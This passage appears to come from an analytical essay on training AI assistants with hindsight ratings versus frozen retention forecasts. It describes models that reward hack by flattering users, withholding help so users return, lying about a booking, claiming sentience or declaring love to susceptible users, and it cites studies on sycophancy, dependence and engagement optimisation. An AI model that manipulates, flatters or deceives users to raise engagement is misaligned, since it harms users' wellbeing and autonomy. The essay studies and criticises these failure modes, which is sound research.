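The loan experiment in the previous section seems to support the opposite advice, since reward hacking returned when approval depended on an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS targets a single-step problem, but they warn that hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step hacks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to use foresight and handle single-step hacks separately with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they would struggle to evaluate unaided.

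In the shop experiment, the customer knew only what the chatbot had said. An overseer who could see the product list would have caught the false claim about 8K without simulating anything, so much of the benefit of hindsight came from giving the rater a missing fact. In the loan task, the problem was the outcome itself, which rewarded the use of nationality.

So hindsight works well if the outcome captures what the user wants. It did in the shop, where the score was based on the customer's own requirement. Retention captures what the company wants, and a student's activity on day 30 is not a judgment of whether the comments on the essay were good.

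A frozen retention predictor resembles Liang and colleagues' world model in one way. Delighting a student doesn't raise the forecast unless similar replies kept students active in the past. But the predictor takes the reply as input, so the policy can still exploit the predictor's errors.

Suppose the student in the essay example rates the assistant's answer again after the essay comes back with a mark. The invented ratings are 0.85 for Plain, 0.45 for Flattering, 0.70 for Hook and 0.60 for Streak. A policy trained on these later ratings would give the Plain answer. Training on immediate ratings led to Flattering, and training on the reply-scored forecast led to Hook, although all three policies have a discount rate of zero.

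The kind of foresight Farquhar and colleagues recommend would probably also lead to Plain. A teacher who judged whether each reply would help the student write better would have little reason to approve of holding back half the comments, even knowing that this brings students back.

### Does a retention forecast protect users better than ratings?

A retention forecast should penalize harm better than an immediate rating does when users discover the harm and leave. The booking assistant that lies about a reservation gets a good immediate rating. A traveller who arrives to find no room may stop using the assistant, so an accurate 30-day forecast would be lower after the lie. A frozen predictor would give that lower forecast only if the old conversations it was trained on contained enough lies of this kind.

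It does much less about harm that users never notice, and it can reward harm that makes them return. Flattery may be both kinds of harm. In the essay example, even with an exact forecast, Flattering would score no lower than Plain.

Flattery may actually increase retention. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who used a sycophantic model trusted it 6% to 9% more than people who used a non-sycophantic one, depending on the study and the kind of trust. Trust reported after an experiment is a weaker measure of retention than a month of use, but if that trust brings people back, even a perfectly accurate retention forecast will favour the flattering reply.

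Logs from people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots provide more worrying evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) measured how many messages followed each kind of message, controlling for its position in the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was over 50% longer.

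This is a correlation in an unusual group, and someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to declare love and to keep typing. But a predictor fitted to such logs would learn the correlation whatever its cause, and would give high forecasts when the chatbot declares love in similar conversations. A policy trained on those forecasts could then learn to declare love to the users most likely to respond, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to target the susceptible 2% of its users.

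Companies can increase engagement by training on one reply at a time. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight chatbot versions Meta deployed after launch beat the baseline in seven-day tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta assessed the versions on engagement, safety and how well they followed instructions. These measures don't show whether engagement rose because users enjoyed better conversations or because they found it harder to stop.

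*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, describes attachment as a predictable consequence of optimising for warmth and continued engagement. Some users became attached even though they knew the chatbot was not conscious. Over time, the chatbot could displace therapy and friendships. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on repeated chatbot use, cites several studies in which this use increased loneliness or emotional dependence. A lonelier user with fewer friends may well be more active after 30 days, which would count as success under the forecast.

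The Hook answer is a mild case of the same problem, and it isn't obviously worse for the student than Flattering. Suppose each half of the comments is worth 1 to the student, and 70% of students come back for the second half. Plain is then worth 2, and Hook is worth 1.7 minus something for the delay. If Flattering contains only half as much useful criticism as Plain, it is worth 1. On these invented figures, switching from ratings to forecasts helps the student with this essay. But an assistant that always withholds something teaches students to keep checking it, and the 1.7 doesn't include that harm.

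Developers could keep the one-step training but forecast an outcome closer to the user's interests. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that every provider offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, with rewards that include reduced regret and sustained progress towards the user's goals. In the reply-scored set-up, this would change only the label that the predictor learns. Developers would ask students after a month whether they were glad of the help, and fit the predictor to the answers.

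Users don't always regret being harmed, though. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Ratings fell well below average where users had evidently acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgments, but not where they had come to believe something false. A forecast of regret would therefore discourage the scripted messages, but users who still believe a conspiracy theory that the assistant confirmed don't yet regret it.
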